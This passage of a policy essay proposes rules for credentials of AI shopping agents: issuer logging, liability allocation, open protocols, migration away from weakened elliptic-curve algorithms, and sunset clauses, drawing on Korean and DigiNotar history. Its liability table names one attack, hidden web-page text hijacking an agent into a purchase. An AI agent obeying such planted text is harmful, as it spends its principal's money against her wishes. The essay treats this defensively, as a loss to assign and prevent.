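A reasonable compromise is to log only the longer-lived certificates of the companies that run agents, and let each company issue its agents' credentials privately. To create false agents, an intruder at the issuer of the company certificates would have to create a false company certificate, which would appear in the log. An intruder inside a company could still create false agents without leaving a record in the log, but only in that company's name.

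### Make the party that can prevent a loss pay for it

Korean banks had little reason to replace a weak certificate while courts let them blame phishing losses on customers. A rule for agents could put each loss on whoever could have prevented it most easily:

| What went wrong | Who should usually pay |
|---|---|
| hidden text on a web page hijacked the agent | the company running the agent |
| an intruder at the issuer created a false credential | the issuer |
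| the shop ignored a limit that it had received | the shop |
| Ana approved a purchase from a fake shop | the company running the agent, unless its screen clearly showed her the problem |

Suppose the scam at rail-deals.example costs 10,000 customers of one agent company 95 euros each in a year, or 950,000 euros in total. A 300,000-euro filter would stop half of the scams. If the company has to refund its customers, the filter saves it 475,000 euros in refunds, so it will buy one. If the customers bear the loss, the company saves 300,000 euros by not buying the filter.

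Ana should get her money back before the companies argue about who was responsible, because they can inspect the agent's records and the issuer's servers and she can't. The law would also have to define "gross negligence" narrowly, or companies could use it to avoid paying, as Kim says Korean banks did.

Companies would pass some of the cost on to customers, and some customers would make false claims. Good credentials would help expose these claims through signed mandates. Liability could also create new lock-in, because a company that pays for every scam may let its agents buy only from large, well-known shops, and small agent companies may struggle to find insurance. Limiting liability for each purchase would reduce both problems but weaken the incentive to prevent the most expensive mistakes.

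### Open protocols and no privileged software

An agent credential should have a public specification and at least two working programs, written by different teams, that can check each other's credentials. The IETF expects this before it promotes a specification to Internet Standard, its highest level. If two teams can write compatible programs, the specification probably doesn't depend on one company's undocumented habits, as the Korean banks' encryption did. A shop can also switch to the second program if someone finds a flaw in the first.

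Writing everything twice costs more, and two teams may read the same rule differently. If a credential gives Ana's limit as 10,000, one program might read it as cents and the other as euros. Shared tests can catch many such mistakes, but agreeing on them takes time, and a company with a finished product will object to the delay.

Security vendors have a better argument against banning privileged software, meaning programs with wide access to the user's computer. Yun and colleagues explain that the Korean programs are meant to protect customers even if malware has already infected the computer, which a web page can't do. But the same access makes flaws in the programs so dangerous, and the researchers found that many lacked even basic limits on who could send them commands.

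Some features could run as browser extensions instead, because the browser reliably identifies which page is calling an extension. The Korean programs rely on a label in the request, which an attacker can forge after taking over the part of the browser that displays pages. Under the rule, a bank or shop could still offer a more powerful program but could not require it as a condition of service, so Ana could buy a train ticket without installing something that can read her files.

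### Plan to replace the algorithms

A signature method may need to be replaced if researchers find a faster way to solve the mathematical problem behind it. Cryptographic agility is the ability to replace an algorithm without rebuilding everything that uses it. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor describes it as knowing where an organisation uses cryptography and having a plan to replace it without disrupting the business.

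For agent credentials, the replacement would go roughly like this:

1. Each credential states which algorithm its issuer used.
2. Shops update their software to accept a second algorithm as well as the first.
3. Issuers begin to sign with the second algorithm.
4. Shops stop accepting the first.

South Korea's policy on SEED, its national cipher, made this kind of change harder. According to Yun and colleagues, the government required banks and public bodies to use SEED partly to protect domestic industry and encourage Korean research. Those aims may help explain why the requirement outlasted the US export limits that had prompted it. Browsers didn't support SEED, so requiring it caused trouble whether or not the cipher was secure.

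Agility became much more urgent in December 2026. On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use, though the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now.

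They did not say which algorithms are weak. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the National Security Agency's (NSA) advice that the problem is in 256-bit elliptic curves, which include a very common key type called P-256. Hurst was more cautious at first, but thinks the March 2027 deadline for P-256 keys in Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) supports this reading. Nobody with direct knowledge has publicly confirmed the inference.

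Others are moving faster too. NIST (2026) told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their switch to post-quantum algorithms. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that NIST will soon set earlier dates for retiring the older algorithms. Otto notes that an executive order had already moved the US government's own deadline from 2035 to 2030. Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, lists eight companies that support the faster switch, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft.

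Hurst's figures show how much preparation matters. About 23% of the web's unexpired certificates depend on a P-256 key at a CA. SSL.com, one of the affected companies, had four intermediate CAs with P-256 keys but already had 48 with larger elliptic-curve keys. Google issued about two-thirds of the affected certificates, and all nine of its own elliptic-curve intermediates used P-256, so it has to set up new ones or use another type of key. Hurst, who founded Google's CA, says the choice made sense at the time. P-256 signatures are smaller and quicker to check, and experts expected a quantum computer to break both sizes of key.

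The last of the four steps is the hardest, because signatures stay unsafe until every relying party has stopped trusting the old keys. Suppose rail.example trusts 100 issuers, and 99 have moved to a secure algorithm. A forger who can work out the remaining issuer's private key can still create credentials that the shop accepts. If the shop doesn't confine issuers, the forger can even impersonate Ana's agent, although her issuer has already upgraded.

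A broken algorithm also damages old evidence. If anyone can work out Ana's private key, her signature on last year's order proves very little, because a forger could have made it yesterday and backdated it. A payment company could protect its records by storing a fingerprint of each order in a dated public log before the algorithm fails.

Agents may have to wait longer than websites for some post-quantum tools, because agent credentials depend mainly on signatures. *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the research organisation MITRE found products already shipping with post-quantum key exchange, which sets up encrypted connections, while post-quantum signatures lagged behind.

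Supporting two algorithms means more code to maintain, and an attacker may try to trick a shop into using the weaker one. Makers of devices that can't accept updates will object most, because they would have to replace those devices. But Soghoian expects a rushed replacement to cost far more than a planned one, and warns that rushing could take important systems offline.

Systems will still need to be able to change algorithms after they move to the post-quantum standards. Shortly before the December warnings, Anthropic published research that weakens the mathematics behind two of those standards. Otto reports that the method poses no practical threat, but that the company is "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. NIST remains confident in the standards. Estonia's experience also suggests caution. It made its identity cards secure again in 2017 by moving them to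 elliptic curves, and some curves are now under suspicion.

### Put an end date on any mandate

Korea's rule had no date on which anyone had to justify keeping it, and it lasted until foreign shoppers' complaints became a political issue. Kim argues that a state-backed standard gains an authority that makes it "remarkably difficult to get rid of". The government prepared a bill to abolish the accredited system in 2018, but legislators did not pass the change until 2020.

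An expiry date is safer than a review date where powerful companies profit from the mandate. A review date requires a ministry to write a report, but the mandate continues if nobody acts on it. If the mandate has an expiry date, it ends unless legislators renew it, so its supporters have to make their case again.

A mandate of three or four years would probably give companies enough time to recover the cost of new software. Before renewing it, legislators should see figures on losses with and without the credential, how many legitimate agents shops turned away, and how long companies took to change issuers. Korea never had reliable figures comparing losses with and without the credential.

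Issuers will reasonably object that they can't plan large investments around a law that may soon disappear, and a sudden lapse could leave shops with no minimum standard. Legislators can avoid much of this if only the parts that name a technology or an issuer expire. The duty to prove the principal's authority could stay.

### One break-in under two sets of rules

Suppose a country has a million shopping agents. An intruder takes over one of its credential issuers on Monday, and the issuer's staff notice on Thursday. Credentials last an hour under both sets of rules, which otherwise differ like this:

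| | Exclusive rules | Neutral rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who can vouch for agents? | one national registry | ten issuers, each confined to 100,000 agents |
| What may a shop accept? | only the registry's credential | any credential that proves the principal's authority |
| What record is public? | none | the certificates of companies that run agents |
| Who pays for a false purchase? | the principal, unless she can disprove it | the issuer, if a break-in there caused the loss |

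On Monday the intruder creates a credential for an agent that supposedly works for Ana, and orders tickets to resell. Under the exclusive rules, the intruder can do this to any of the million principals, at any shop. Under the neutral rules, the intruder can do it only with the compromised issuer's 100,000 agents, provided that shops enforce the limits. The false company certificate also appears in a public log, so the company behind Ana's agent might find it on Tuesday if it checks the log.

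On Thursday the national registry faces a choice much like the Dutch government's after the DigiNotar break-in. If it stops issuing credentials, all million agents will stop working within an hour, because the law bars shops from accepting anything else. If it continues issuing them, the intruder may be able to continue the attack. Ana can buy her own ticket on the railway's website, but a hospital whose agents order supplies overnight may have nobody available to take over.

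Under the neutral rules, shops can reject the compromised issuer and keep serving the other 900,000 agents. A company that has already arranged a second issuer could move its agents the same day, while one that hasn't might need a week. The neutral system therefore recovers quickly only if companies arrange a second issuer in advance, for a failure that may never happen, and the law may have to require them to.

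The exclusive system does make a failure easier to communicate, because every shop knows the registry and can follow a single announcement. With ten issuers, rail.example has to learn which one failed, and a careless shop might accept false credentials for weeks. A shared list of withdrawn issuers, which shops' software checks every hour, would solve most of this problem. But whoever maintains the list could also use it to exclude a competitor, so issuers need a way to appeal.

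When Ana disputes the charge under the exclusive rules, she has to show that a correctly issued credential was false, and most of the evidence is on the registry's servers. Under the neutral rules, the issuer refunds her if it can afford to. DigiNotar went bankrupt within weeks of the news of its break-in, so issuers should have to carry insurance.

If the flaw is in the algorithm instead, the neutral system loses much of its advantage, because all ten issuers may use the same algorithm. A national registry with its software ready could switch every agent within a day. Ten issuers and thousands of shops would move at different speeds, and the slowest shops would stay exposed. Even a neutral system therefore needs someone with the power to set a deadline, as Google did on the web by setting one for Chrome, although its own CA had the most certificates to replace.
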